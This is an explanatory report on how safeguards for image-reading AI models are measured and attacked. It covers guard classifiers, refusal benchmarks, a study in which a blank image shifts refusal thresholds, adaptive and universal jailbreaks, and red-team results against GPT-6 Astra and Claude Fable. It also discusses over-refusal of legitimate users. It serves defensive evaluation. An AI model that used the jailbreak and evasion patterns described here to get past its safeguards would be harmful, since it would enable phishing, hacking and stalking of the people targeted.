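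SafeAtlas Guard also gives a risk score from 0 to 100. If $p(\ell)$ is the probability it assigns to level $\ell$, with 1 the safest and 5 the most dangerous, the score is

$$s = 100\times\frac{\mu-1}{4},\qquad \mu=\sum_{\ell=1}^{5}\ell\,p(\ell)$$

If the guard gives probabilities of 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 to the five levels, the average level $\mu$ is 4 and the score is 75. A service can choose the score at which it blocks a request, so a children's app can set a lower threshold than a research tool. Small differences in score mean little. When two scores were less than five points apart, people ranked the pair in the same order as the guard only 34.4 per cent of the time, compared with 96.6 per cent for scores at least 50 points apart.

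Wang and colleagues measured how well the guard detects harm with a figure called F1, which combines two rates. Recall ($R$) is the share of harmful cases that the guard flags, and precision ($P$) is the share of its flags that are right:

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

The largest version of SafeAtlas Guard, with about eight billion parameters, had an average F1 score of 79.7 per cent on seven outside tests with images, compared with 75.6 per cent for the best existing guard. A guard has an F1 score of 80 per cent if, for example, it catches 80 per cent of harmful cases and 80 per cent of its flags are correct.

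Part of that lead may come from tuning. Wang and colleagues set SafeAtlas Guard's blocking threshold on each test's own validation data where it existed, and a guard that gives only a yes-or-no verdict can't be tuned this way. Even with this advantage, SafeAtlas Guard still makes many errors, and an F1 score doesn't show whether they are mostly missed harms or false alarms.

COMIC, from Oaphy and colleagues, requires no new training. Suppose a user uploads a page of instructions and types "Explain step 3". COMIC identifies the operation (explaining) and the type of target (a numbered step). It uses OCR and an object detector to list parts of the page that might be the target, keeps the five best matches, and estimates the risk of carrying out the operation on each. It forwards the request to the model only if

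$$\max_i r_i<\tau_s \quad\text{and}\quad q\ge\tau_q$$

where $r_i$ is the risk for target $i$, $q$ is the quality of the evidence about what the user means, and $\tau_s$ and $\tau_q$ are fixed thresholds. One dangerous candidate is enough to block the request, and so is poor evidence. If the request doesn't point to a particular part of the picture, COMIC falls back on a general check of the typed text and the image.

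Oaphy and colleagues tested COMIC on four open-weight models. In a set of 500 jailbreak attempts that place harmful content inside images, 11.95 to 58.58 per cent succeeded without COMIC, depending on the model, and about 0.1 per cent succeeded with it. In a more varied set of 150 attacks, about 3 per cent succeeded with COMIC, although a rival defence, Immune, did slightly better on two of the models. COMIC added 0.24 to 0.65 seconds to each request.

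These figures are less precise than they look. A single success in 500 attempts would be 0.2 per cent, so the 0.08 per cent reported for two of the models can't come from a simple count of successes. All four models also scored higher on harmless visual questions with COMIC than without it, and one rose from 20.0 to 24.9. COMIC only forwards or blocks a request, so it can't improve an answer. Some of the differences must come from the scoring or from variation between runs. The drop in successful attacks is too large to be explained this way, but the tested models are old and the attacks didn't adapt to the defence.

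COMIC also can't judge a target that its OCR or object detector misses. It scores each part of a picture separately, so it is weaker when individually harmless parts are harmful in combination. Oaphy and colleagues suggest that a later version should reason about how the parts relate.

### Open-weight models

A downloaded open-weight model comes with only one of these layers, refusal training, which the user can remove with further training. A company that offers the model as an online service can add the other layers back, but someone who runs it privately can leave them out. Guard models therefore help a responsible operator limit misuse by its customers, but they don't constrain an operator who wants to misuse the model.

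Several developers publish guard models that others can add to their own systems, including Meta's Llama Guard and Nvidia's Nemotron Content Safety. Google's ShieldGemma 2 classifies images, while Qwen3Guard, from the Chinese developer Qwen, handles only text. Wang and colleagues released SafeAtlas Guard in three sizes, along with its code and training data. Developers can place COMIC in front of an open-weight model without changing the model.

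The tests by Wang and colleagues show how much the available guards differ. The figures are average F1 scores for detecting harmful content:

| Guard model | Seven tests with pictures | Four text-only tests |
|---|---|---|
| SafeAtlas Guard, 8 billion parameters | 79.7% | 83.7% |
| GuardReasoner-VL, 3 billion | 75.6% | 78.8% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety, 4 billion | 69.8% | 79.7% |
| Llama Guard 4, 12 billion | 45.1% | 74.4% |
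| Llama Guard 3 Vision, 11 billion | 28.7% | 71.7% |

All five did worse on the tests with pictures, as did every other image-reading guard in the comparison. The picture tests may simply be harder, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of images. The choice of tests may also partly explain Llama Guard's low average. On one test, in which guards judge only whether a picture on its own is harmful, Llama Guard 4 scored 18.3 per cent and Llama Guard 3 Vision scored zero. But Llama Guard 4 scored only about 52 per cent on each of the two tests in which guards judge answers to requests with pictures. An operator who assumes that a well-known guard screens images as well as it screens text could be badly wrong.

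Publishing a guard also carries a risk. The training data for SafeAtlas Guard includes harmful requests and answers, and Wang and colleagues warn that people could use this data to produce or refine such material. But publication also lets other researchers check the labels and find the guard's mistakes, which they can't easily do with the private classifiers used with Astra and Fable.

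## Whether refusals carry over from text to images

When someone runs an open-weight model without filters or monitoring, the model's own refusals are the only safeguard. Developers began training language models to refuse typed requests before those models could read images. Those refusals might not carry over to images for several plausible reasons, but few experiments test these reasons directly.

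### Why text training might fall short

A model trained to refuse harmful text may not refuse a picture with the same meaning if its internal vectors for the two differ too much. Refusal training on text teaches the model to refuse when certain patterns appear in those vectors. A picture reaches the language model through the image encoder and the projector, and may not produce those patterns.

*Risk Awareness Injection* (2026) looks for this gap inside a model. It uses harmful keywords from six categories of risk to mark out an "unsafe" region among the model's internal vectors. It then measures, layer by layer, how closely the image tokens point towards that region. The measure is cosine similarity, which for two vectors $v$ and $u$ is

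$$\cos(v,u)=\frac{v\cdot u}{\lVert v\rVert\,\lVert u\rVert}$$

A value of 1 means the vectors point the same way, and 0 means they are perpendicular. In Qwen2-VL, an open-weight model, the tokens of harmful pictures lay far from the unsafe region. When an attack succeeded, the similarity faded in the later layers, so little remained when the model produced its answer.

That result fits the explanation but doesn't prove it. A list of keywords only crudely represents what a model has learned about danger, and a picture's vectors may be some distance from any list of words, harmful or not. Qwen2-VL is also older than the five models that Ma and colleagues tested in January 2026.

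The harm may instead come only from the combination of image and text, as in the rooftop case, so text training contains no harmful sentence for the model to learn from.

Developers may also have too few training examples with pictures. *MSR-Align* (2025) argues that training on fixed refusals falls short when a request is indirect or depends on what a picture shows. It recommends training models on examples of reasoning about the picture and the safety policy before answering, and reports that this improves safety while preserving usefulness. But this training adds both pictures and written reasoning, so we can't tell how much the pictures contributed to the improvement. To test this directly, researchers could train copies of one model on increasing numbers of image examples and keep everything else the same.

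GPT-4V, with its refusal system, rejected screenshots of harmful sentences in 2023, so developers can apparently overcome the obstacle of a picture's numerical form, at least for written words. If the gap between text and images comes from a shortage of examples, it should narrow as developers add more. Extra examples may help less with harmful combinations, because nobody can list every pair of innocent things that becomes dangerous together.

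### Five models in January 2026

Ma and colleagues tested five models that read images: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8 and Grok 4.1 Fast. They were current in January 2026, but newer models have since replaced them. The main measure was the safe rate, the share of prompts that a model refused or answered harmlessly.

One part of the test took 4,852 harmful prompts with pictures from four existing benchmarks and added nothing to get past refusals. The other part used 8,138 prompts from three adversarial benchmarks, which are fixed collections of jailbreak attempts that other researchers had prepared.

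| Benchmark | What it tests | Prompts | Lowest safe rate | Highest safe rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MemeSafetyBench | Harm implied by internet memes | 390 | 55.38% (Grok 4.1 Fast) | 88.69% (GPT-5.2) |
| MIS | Harm that emerges from several pictures together | 510 | 65.10% (Grok 4.1 Fast) | 90.20% (GPT-5.2) |
| USB-SafeBench | A wide range of narrowly defined risks | 3,785 | 63.95% (Grok 4.1 Fast) | 92.66% (GPT-5.2) |
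| SIUO | A harmless picture and harmless text that are dangerous together | 167 | 87.43% (Grok 4.1 Fast) | 98.17% (Qwen3-VL) |
| VLJailbreakBench (adversarial) | Pairs of pictures and text that other models refined as attacks | 2,738 | 41.72% (Doubao 1.8) | 98.54% (GPT-5.2) |
| JailbreakV-28K (adversarial) | Jailbreaks written for text-only models, adapted to prompts with pictures | 360 | 55.56% (Doubao 1.8) | 98.33% (GPT-5.2) |
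| MM-SafetyBench (adversarial) | Pictures that mislead the model into unsafe answers | 5,040 | 78.75% (Doubao 1.8) | 94.84% (GPT-5.2) |

On the four ordinary benchmarks, average safe rates ranged from 67.97 per cent for Grok 4.1 Fast to 92.14 per cent for GPT-5.2. This means Grok 4.1 Fast answered about one harmful prompt in three unsafely, and GPT-5.2 about one in 13. On the adversarial benchmarks, safe rates ranged from 58.68 per cent for Doubao 1.8 to 97.24 per cent for GPT-5.2.

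These averages give every benchmark the same weight, so the 360 prompts in JailbreakV-28K count as much as the 5,040 in MM-SafetyBench. Weighting by the number of prompts would raise Doubao's adversarial average from 58.68 to about 65 per cent. Qwen3-VL would lose its lead of more than three points over Gemini, with both at about 80 per cent, and GPT-5.2 would still be far ahead.

All five models scored higher on SIUO, the benchmark that contains the rooftop photograph, than on any of the other ordinary benchmarks. Ma and colleagues conclude that models handle harm that appears only when an image and text are combined comparatively well. If so, such harm would be a poor explanation for weak refusals.

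However, only Qwen3Guard, the guard model that processes text alone, judged whether the answers were safe, and it did so without the photograph. The high scores on SIUO may therefore partly reflect harmful answers that it failed to flag. This matters less when the answer itself contains something openly dangerous, because the answer is part of the text that Qwen3Guard checks.

All five models scored lower on MIS, which requires them to relate several pictures to one another, than on SIUO. Qwen3-VL, which had the best score on SIUO, scored 74.51 per cent on MIS, and the other four models scored between 7 and 28 points lower than they had on SIUO. The two benchmarks contain different requests, so the need to combine pictures may not account for the whole difference.

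With only one judge, small differences between models are also unreliable. Qwen3-VL and Gemini 3 Pro were less than one point apart on the ordinary benchmarks, and a few dozen changed verdicts could reverse their order. Qwen develops both Qwen3Guard and Qwen3-VL, which is another reason to want a second judge.

Some of the verdicts are also debatable. In one example that Ma and colleagues classify as a failure, GPT-5.2 analysed a picture of an email and listed psychological tactics typical of phishing. Someone planning a fraud could use that list, but so could a company teaching its staff to recognise phishing. The answer counts as a failure in a safe rate either way. Other failures were clearer, such as answers that warned about the request and then supplied the harmful material.

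### A higher score on images than on text

Ma and colleagues also tested the same five models on text jailbreaks. GPT-5.2 gave a safe answer to only 54.26 per cent of them, compared with 97.24 per cent of the adversarial prompts with pictures. Every other model also scored higher with pictures:

| Model | Ordinary image prompts, safe | Adversarial image prompts, safe | Adversarial text prompts, safe | Adversarial text prompts, refused |
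|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 92.14% | 97.24% | 54.26% | 80.76% |
| Qwen3-VL | 83.32% | 78.89% | 33.42% | 42.07% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 82.53% | 75.44% | 41.17% | 59.68% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 67.97% | 68.34% | 46.39% | 66.69% |
| Doubao 1.8 | 72.04% | 58.68% | 31.43% | 38.52% |

These results don't show that images are safer than text, because the two tests used different requests and different attacks. For text, Ma and colleagues applied 30 kinds of attack to each of 100 harmful requests. Some attacks ran over several turns and adapted to the model's answers, and these were among the most consistently effective. The image prompts were fixed in advance. Ma and colleagues left out image attacks that repeatedly query the model being tested, because generating the pictures takes too long and gives unstable results.

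Prompts labelled "adversarial" are also not always harder for models. GPT-5.2 did better on the adversarial image prompts than on the ordinary ones, and Grok did about equally well on both. An attack that worked on models from 2023 or 2024 may be easy for a later model to recognise, especially if developers have since trained against it.

Part of the gap may come from the scoring. In the image test, Ma and colleagues define a safe response as one that refuses or is harmless, so every refusal counts as safe. In the text test, a response could count as a refusal and still be unsafe, for example if the model declined and then gave harmful details. GPT-5.2 refused 80.76 per cent of the text prompts, so at least 26.5 per cent of its responses were refusals that the judge considered unsafe:

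$$80.76-54.26=26.50$$

Under the image test's definition, GPT-5.2 would score at least 80.76 per cent on text, which would cut its gap from 43 points to at most 16.5. Grok's gap would almost disappear, while Qwen3-VL's would still be as large as 37 points. Different definitions can therefore explain much of the gap for some models but not for others. The image test's definition is generous, because a response that begins with a refusal can still do harm.

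Ma and colleagues' text results also differ between their paper and its project page, *A Safety Report*. The image averages are the same in both, but GPT-5.2's worst-case score for text, the share of harmful requests on which it withstands every attack, is 82 per cent on the page and 6 per cent in the paper. A worst-case score should normally be lower than an average over the same attacks, so 82 per cent doesn't fit with an average of 54.26 per cent. The two worst-case scores probably come from different versions of the test.

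Ma and colleagues expect GPT-5.2's strong image results to hold up against attacks that query the model repeatedly, but they didn't test this. Their text results give reason to doubt it, because GPT-5.2 also did well on ordinary text prompts but much worse under attack. Testing whether the image results hold would require attackers who adapt to the model.

The ordinary prompts allow a somewhat better comparison between text and images, because neither set includes deliberate attacks on a particular model. Ma and colleagues used five text benchmarks, one of which, BBQ, measures social bias more than refusal. Without BBQ, the image average is about 2 points higher than the text average for GPT-5.2 and Grok. It is about 3 points lower for Gemini, 6 for Qwen3-VL and 13 for Doubao. These figures are only a rough guide because the requests still differ, but they suggest that refusals carry over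 to images well in some models and less well in others, with no general collapse.

### What an irrelevant picture does

In *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) ran a cleaner experiment, sending the same requests with and without a plain white image. They tested 17 open-weight models, five of them with reasoning mode both on and off, for a total of 22 settings.

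The requests came from an existing collection called OR-Bench. Of these, 655 were harmful and 1,319 sounded risky but were harmless, such as a question about creating a fake online persona for a prank. Using both sets made it possible to tell whether a model had become worse at recognising harm or just more or less willing to refuse.

Let $H$ be the share of harmful requests that a model refuses and $F$ the share of harmless ones. The function $z$ converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve, so that 50 per cent becomes 0 and about 84 per cent becomes 1. Two quantities then describe the model's behaviour:

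$$d'=z(H)-z(F),\qquad c=-\tfrac12\bigl(z(H)+z(F)\bigr)$$

The first, $d'$, measures how well the model's refusals separate harmful requests from harmless ones. The second, $c$, is the refusal threshold, and a lower value means that the model refuses more requests of both kinds. In the setting with the largest rise in refusals of harmless requests, the white image raised $F$ from 40.0 to 74.1 per cent and $H$ from 90.1 to 96.8 per cent. This lowers $c$ by 0.73, from about −0.52 to −1.25.

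The white image clearly shifted the threshold in 17 of the 22 settings, making models stricter in 10 and looser in 7. The largest rise in refusals of harmless requests was 34.1 percentage points, and the largest fall in refusals of harmful requests was 32.5 points. In 14 settings, the image clearly changed refusal rates for both harmless and harmful requests, and the two rates always rose or fell together.

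Everyday photographs produced shifts similar to those from blank images in most settings. Zhang and colleagues could compare the images with neutral text of the same length in 15 settings. In 11 of them, the text did not reproduce the effect, so the longer input was not the cause. In the other four, they couldn't separate the effect of the image from the effect of length.

None of the three explanations for weak transfer fits this result well. A white rectangle contains no harmful content that the model could fail to detect, and it adds no meaning to the request. The shift seems to arise after the model has processed the request, at the stage that determines whether it answers. These models process their input from left to right, so an image placed after a request cannot change how the model processes its words. The threshold still shifted clearly in 14 of the 19 settings where the image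 came after the request.

Zhang and colleagues also altered the internal state of one model. The white image raised this model's refusals of 100 harmless requests from 44 to 81. They measured the average change that the image made to the model's internal state just before it began to answer. Adding that change when there was no image raised refusals from 44 to 65, and subtracting it when the image was present lowered them from 81 to 64. Random changes of the same size had no clear effect. The measured change therefore accounts for about half of the image's effect in that model, though the test covered only harmless requests.

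It is less clear why some models become stricter and others looser. One model shifted in opposite directions depending on whether its reasoning mode was on, and two versions of another model shifted in opposite directions even though they share a basic design. Zhang and colleagues also cite an earlier finding that a white image made one model refuse more safe requests after safety training with pictures. Such training might teach a model to treat any picture as a warning sign, but the experiment doesn't establish this.

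In an earlier study of ten open-weight models, Li and colleagues concluded that refusal depends mainly on the text rather than the image. Zhang and colleagues call this incorrect, but their own figures suggest a milder criticism. The text still had the greater influence, though an irrelevant white image mattered far more than the earlier conclusion would suggest. Across the 22 settings, the wording of harmful and harmless requests produced an average separation ($d'$) of about 1.74, while the white image moved the threshold by an average of 0.42 on the same scale.

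The results depend less on a single judge than those of Ma and colleagues. A second automated judge gave the same verdict as the first on 95.3 per cent of 85,927 answers, and all 16 shifts that were clear under both judges went in the same direction under each. But the experiment covered only open-weight models without filters around them, so it doesn't show whether GPT-6 Astra or Claude would behave the same way.

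Operators of open-weight models should test refusals with images attached. A filter that looks for harmful pictures will not flag a white rectangle. Testing only with text could also miss the opposite problem, where a model refuses a designer's request because a harmless sketch is attached but would have accepted the same request as text alone.

### OpenAI's tests on GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's image tests of GPT-6 Astra belong to a series that began with ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can operate a computer. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published in July, gives results for several generations. The table shows the share of responses that were not unsafe, with results from a separate text test for comparison:

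| Category | GPT-5.2, text and pictures | GPT-5.6 Sol, text and pictures | GPT-5.6 Sol, separate text test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 98.8% | 99.9% | 98.2% |
| Extremism | 98.7% | 97.5% | 96.2% |
| Self-harm | 98.6% | 98.9% | 94.5% |
| Sexual content | 99.8% | 98.6% | 94.8% |

GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher with pictures than with text in all four categories, much as GPT-5.2 did in the adversarial tests by Ma and colleagues. Again, the scores don't show that pictures make the model safer, because OpenAI made the text test hard by building it around cases that its existing models handled badly.

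The choice of test also matters when comparing OpenAI's results with outside ones. On average, GPT-5.2 answered safely about 99 per cent of the time in OpenAI's four image categories, but 92.14 per cent of the time on the ordinary image benchmarks that Ma and colleagues used. That is roughly one unsafe answer in 100 compared with one in 13. Both figures could be accurate, since their benchmarks include memes, sets of several pictures and a wider range of harms.

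OpenAI reported in September that Astra generally improved on Sol. The improvement must have been small in absolute terms if the tests and grading stayed about the same, because Sol already gave unsafe responses in at most 2.5 per cent of cases in any category and scored 99.9 per cent on hate. Scores this close to the maximum are reassuring about the tested requests, but they make it hard to tell whether a new model is much safer than the last one.

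The four categories in the July results also leave out the main concerns about sketch-to-code models and photographs, such as copying a login page, identifying a stranger or working out where someone lives. A model could score almost perfectly in all four and still build a convincing copy of a bank's website from a screenshot.

The tests also don't estimate how often failures happen in everyday use. OpenAI estimated this for GPT-5.6 Sol by using the new model to replay past ChatGPT conversations. It predicted, for example, that about 8.6 in every 100,000 turns would break the company's rules on harassment. But OpenAI excluded conversations with images or other non-text material, so there is no matching estimate for requests with images.

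## Whether refusals survive attackers who adapt

OpenAI's models scored almost perfectly on the company's image tests, but those tests used a fixed list of requests. Someone who wants a copy of a bank's login page can read the refusal, change the request and try again. A model may do much worse against such an attacker than it did on the tests.

### What fixed tests miss

A fixed test sends every model the same prompts, so it is easy to repeat and useful for comparing models. But developers can train their models against known attacks, and a high score then shows only that a model resists those attacks. In adaptive tests, human or automated attackers can react to the model's answers.

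In June 2026, Anthropic published results for Claude Fable 5 against both known and new jailbreaks. An outside partner tried 30 publicly known jailbreaks against the cyber safeguards, and Fable 5 complied with none of the harmful requests. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, then developed a new jailbreak within a few hours of getting access. With this jailbreak, Fable 5 answered individual questions about offensive hacking.

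Anthropic's own tests produced a similar contrast. On its fixed set of harmful requests, Claude Opus 4.8 responded harmlessly 97.46 per cent of the time and Fable 5 96.94 per cent. Anthropic also built an automated attacker that had up to 400 turns to get a model to complete an offensive hacking task. It succeeded on 57 per cent of the tasks with Opus 4.8 and 5 per cent with Fable 5. Judging by the fixed scores alone, the two models would seem about equally safe. The two results don't conflict, because the fixed set covers 16 policy areas while the attacker tested only hacking, where Fable 5 has extra classifiers.

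### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Suppose a model resists each attempt with probability $q$, and the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one has no bearing on the next. The chance that the model resists all $n$ attempts is

$$P(\text{resists all }n)=q^n$$

| Resistance per attempt | Resists all 10 | Resists all 100 | Resists all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90.4% | 36.6% | 0.004% |
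| 99.9% | 99.0% | 90.5% | 36.8% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99.0% | 90.5% |

A model that resists 99 per cent of attempts has about a 37 per cent chance of resisting 100 in a row, while one that resists 99.9 per cent has about a 90 per cent chance. A fixed test can easily miss that difference. On 200 prompts, the weaker model would fail about twice and the stronger one probably not at all.

Real attempts are not independent. The general formula is

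$$P(\text{resists all }n)=q_1\,q_2\cdots q_n$$

where $q_i$ is the chance that the model resists attempt $i$ after resisting all the earlier ones. These chances may rise or fall as the attack goes on.

Attack success rates tend to rise when an attacker merely repeats similar attempts. An average resistance of 99 per cent could mean that every request has a 1 per cent chance of getting through on each attempt, in which case the model would withstand 100 independent attempts for only about 37 per cent of requests. The same average could also mean that one request in 100 always gets through and the rest never do. Repetition would then make no difference, and the model would still withstand 99 per cent of requests after 100 attempts at each.

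GPT-5.2's safe rate of 54.26 per cent against the 30 kinds of text jailbreak that Ma and colleagues tried shows how large this effect can be. If the attacks had been independent, GPT-5.2 would have withstood all 30 on about one request in 90 million:

$$0.5426^{30}\approx 1.1\times10^{-8}$$

Even the lower of the two published worst-case scores was 6 per cent. Some requests were evidently much harder to get past the model than others.

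A model is less likely to withstand repeated attempts if the attacker learns from each refusal. Suppose a model has a 99.9 per cent chance of resisting the first attempt, and each refusal teaches the attacker enough to lower that chance by 0.01 percentage points. The model would still resist the hundredth attempt 98.9 per cent of the time, a change that few tests would detect. But its chance of resisting all 100 attempts would be about 55 per cent, compared with about 90 per cent if the attacker learned nothing.

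Refusals can also fail all at once. A universal jailbreak works on most or all harmful requests in an area such as hacking, so whoever has one no longer needs many attempts and can share it with people who could never have found it themselves. The time it takes to find the first one then matters most, which is why AISI reports many of its results in hours.

Providers adapt too, for example by training a filter to catch a jailbreak once they know about it. But someone who runs an open-weight model privately can keep testing jailbreaks on it for as long as they like.

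### OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra both a fixed and an adaptive jailbreak test. Like OpenAI's main safety benchmarks, both ran without the outer safeguards.

For the fixed test, attacking models such as GPT-Red wrote prompts designed to jailbreak earlier GPT models. Half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to generate Astra's training data. The first two columns of figures show the share of attacks that each model resisted:

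| Subject | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Astra's lowest possible score on the unfamiliar attacker (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 5.8% | 97.3% | 94.6% |
| Biology, severe | 10.3% | 98.2% | 96.4% |
| Violence, moderate | 21.6% | 94.7% | 89.4% |
| Violence, severe | 48.3% | 98.3% | 96.6% |
| Cybersecurity | 59.0% | 91.5% | 83.0% |

OpenAI had announced the cybersecurity result, 91.5 per cent compared with 59 per cent, two days before the release. The comparison exaggerates the improvement because the attackers had aimed at older models, and almost any other model would do better on attacks chosen for defeating those models. OpenAI says it expected the older models to score low and that their scores don't represent performance on real traffic.

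Astra's own score is more informative than the gap. The published figures combine the two halves of each test, but they set a limit on how badly Astra can have done against the unfamiliar attacker. Even if it resisted every cyber prompt from familiar attackers, it must have resisted 83 per cent of the others to reach 91.5 per cent overall:

$$2\times 91.5-100=83$$

Astra's robustness therefore extends beyond the attackers it trained against. But none of the prompts came from someone studying Astra's answers, and about one in 12 cyber prompts still succeeded.

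The adaptive test addresses the first of these points. Its attackers can respond to the model's answers and change strategy over several turns. OpenAI allows $n$ attempts and counts the model as successful only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. This directly measures the chance of resisting all $n$ attempts, without assuming that they are independent.

OpenAI presents these results as a chart and reports that Astra improved on earlier models. OpenAI kept these attackers out of training and describes them as "quite different" from the ones it trained against, so the improvement is better evidence than the fixed scores. But the attackers came from OpenAI's own red-teaming exercises, and a worst-case score reflects only the worst that a particular set of attackers achieved within their budget.

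OpenAI's description of the two jailbreak tests doesn't mention images, and its separate image tests didn't include attackers who adapt. The 91.5 per cent figure therefore doesn't show how well Astra would resist someone who could change the picture as well as the words. Ma and colleagues left such attacks out because generating pictures takes time. That would slow a real attacker too, but someone with a single goal needs far fewer pictures than a benchmark with thousands of prompts.

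### Red-teaming with the safeguards switched on

Before Astra's release, OpenAI gave four private red-teaming organisations access that included feedback on which safeguard had blocked them. None found a jailbreak serious enough to meet OpenAI's criteria. OpenAI's own automated searches found new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop software exploits. The company says it has since added mitigations.

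Those searches found jailbreaks of Astra that four skilled teams with less information had missed. The searches could draw on the model's private reasoning and OpenAI's internal safeguard policies, which an outsider would lack. They also used a lot of computing, with one portion taking the equivalent of about 200,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 chip, counting only the model under attack.

Anthropic expected Fable 5's cyber classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts. AISI got a jailbreak working on single questions within a few hours, then needed about two more days to extend it to longer tasks. In those tasks the model sometimes carried out several malicious steps, but AISI could not yet reliably get it to complete a whole task. Whether the classifiers met Anthropic's expectation depends on whether answers to single questions count as a break. AISI was still testing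 when Fable 5 came out, and it warned against comparing Fable 5 with other models by how long the jailbreak took.

Anthropic's two reports on Fable models describe several other tests by outsiders, all of them on hacking:

| Who attacked | Target | Effort | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public bug bounty | Opus 4.8 with safeguards like Fable 5's | About 100,000 attempts over roughly 1,000 hours | Two jailbreaks, each limited to one task |
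| Private bug bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreak |
| Trajectory Labs | Mostly Opus 4.8 with safeguards like Fable 5's | Five days to adapt an earlier jailbreak | One browser exploit, plus some simpler tasks |
| 10a Labs | Mostly Opus 4.8 with safeguards like Fable 5's | About 20 hours | No jailbreak |
| Trajectory Labs | Fable 5.1 | About 74 hours, over 6,500 requests | No working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone |
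| 10a Labs | Fable 5.1 | Over 6,700 prompts | Nothing usable in an attack |
| Gray Swan's automated attacker | Fable 5.1 | 200 harmful or dual-use questions | Useful information on two, both dual-use |

None of these testers found a universal jailbreak. In a separate statement on access to its models, Anthropic says that government, private and internal teams together spent thousands of hours on Fable 5 before its launch.

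The public bounty's success rate of one in 50,000 is less reassuring than it looks. Entrants couldn't connect their own software to the model, which ruled out highly automated attacks, and they couldn't return to an earlier point in a conversation after a block. A real attacker may face neither restriction. The rate also averages over all entrants, although the best attackers pose the greatest risk.

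Firms under contract to Anthropic tested Fable 5.1, and Anthropic reviewed their findings and decided which ones counted as failures. Trajectory Labs reported 11 possible breaks. After reading the transcripts, Anthropic concluded that Fable 5.1 had mostly given help that its policy allows. That conclusion may well be right, but a stricter reviewer could have counted more failures from the same 74 hours of testing.

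Hackers and developers have also disagreed publicly about what counts as a jailbreak. SecurityWeek reported in *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* that a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 shortly after its launch, and that Anthropic replied that this was not a real jailbreak. That month, a US export-control directive interrupted access to the model. In *Redeploying Fable 5*, Anthropic describes new safeguards added in response and says the industry needs a consistent way to assess jailbreaks.

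Anthropic has proposed judging a jailbreak by how much it adds to what an attacker can already do, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily others can find it. Quartz (2026) reported that the company is developing a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Anthropic also invites security researchers to submit possible cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 for review. It says it knows of no "critical" jailbreak of Fable 5 or 5.1, meaning one that is universal, easy to find and easy to use on a model that adds a lot to an attacker's abilities. That statement does not rule out many less severe jailbreaks.

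### Inherent brittleness and the cost of an attack

Refusal training works from examples, but the number of possible requests is unlimited, so critics can argue that some gap will always remain. The evidence so far supports them. AISI has found a way past the safeguards of every system it has tested, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. OpenAI thinks that universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model built with deep learning, and Anthropic doesn't expect its classifiers to be perfect. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection about missing context goes further, because it implies that a model would sometimes help an offender who didn't try to deceive it.

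Developers reply that a safeguard can be useful without being unbreakable, provided that breaking it takes enough effort. The effort required has risen sharply in some areas. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Chatbots Highly Vulnerable to Jailbreaks, UK Researchers Find* reported that in an early round of tests by the AI Security Institute (AISI), four models gave harmful responses in 90 to 100 per cent of cases when researchers repeated the same basic attacks five times. In December 2025, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compared two models released six months apart and found that the later one took experts 40 times as much effort to jailbreak. The time needed to find a universal jailbreak had grown from minutes to several hours. In May 2026, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reported that AISI's red team had needed about six hours to get hacking tips from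 OpenAI's newest chatbot.

The 40-fold increase applied only to certain kinds of malicious request. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the leader of AISI's red team says one model took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harms. He attributes the progress to effort and investment, not to models becoming more capable. This counts against the strongest version of the brittleness argument, since developers can evidently increase resistance by investing in it. It also means resistance won't improve by itself in areas where they don't invest.

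Adding layers of safeguards makes attacks even harder if the layers fail on different requests. OpenAI therefore trains Astra's refusals on biology separately from its classifiers. OpenAI's analysis of biological threats also assumes that a would-be attacker needs tailored help at many stages, so one harmful answer is not enough. If one attempt in 100 succeeds, a person who needs 20 answers has to make about 2,000 attempts on average. Each attempt gives the provider another chance to notice, but a universal jailbreak would remove most of that protection.

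The reply is less convincing for a copied login page, because a fraudster needs only one. Getting one takes 100 attempts on average at the same success rate, and it usually took far fewer with the models in PhishGen, which rarely refused. Newer models may refuse more, but the heaviest investment in classifiers and red-teaming has been aimed at preventing help with hacking and biological weapons. For phishing pages, the time needed to get past the safeguards may be closer to AISI's ten minutes than its five hours, though even a little extra effort may put off a beginner who gives up after a few refusals.

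## What the safeguards cost legitimate users

A few refusals may put off a designer with a deadline as well as a beginner who wants a phishing page. Over-refusal, or declining legitimate requests, is hard to avoid with images because honest and dishonest users often upload the same ones.

### What a model can know about the user

A shop owner who has lost the code for her website might ask a model to rebuild it from a screenshot. A security trainer might ask for an imitation login page to show staff what to look out for, and a blind man might ask what the woman in a photograph looks like. The first request could also come from a fraudster, the second from a phisher who wants to rob the staff, and the third from someone who plans to follow the woman.

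The model has the picture, the typed request and the earlier conversation. It may also have standing instructions in which a business describes its app, and some services add information from the account's history. The details of a request can also help show its purpose, since a trainer who needs a picture for a slide doesn't need a form that stores passwords.

A user's stated purpose is weak evidence of intent because anyone can type one. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports that the model's failures in several subject areas were concentrated in requests with a seemingly harmless framing. Training a model to give more weight to stated purposes helps both honest users and those who lie about their intent.

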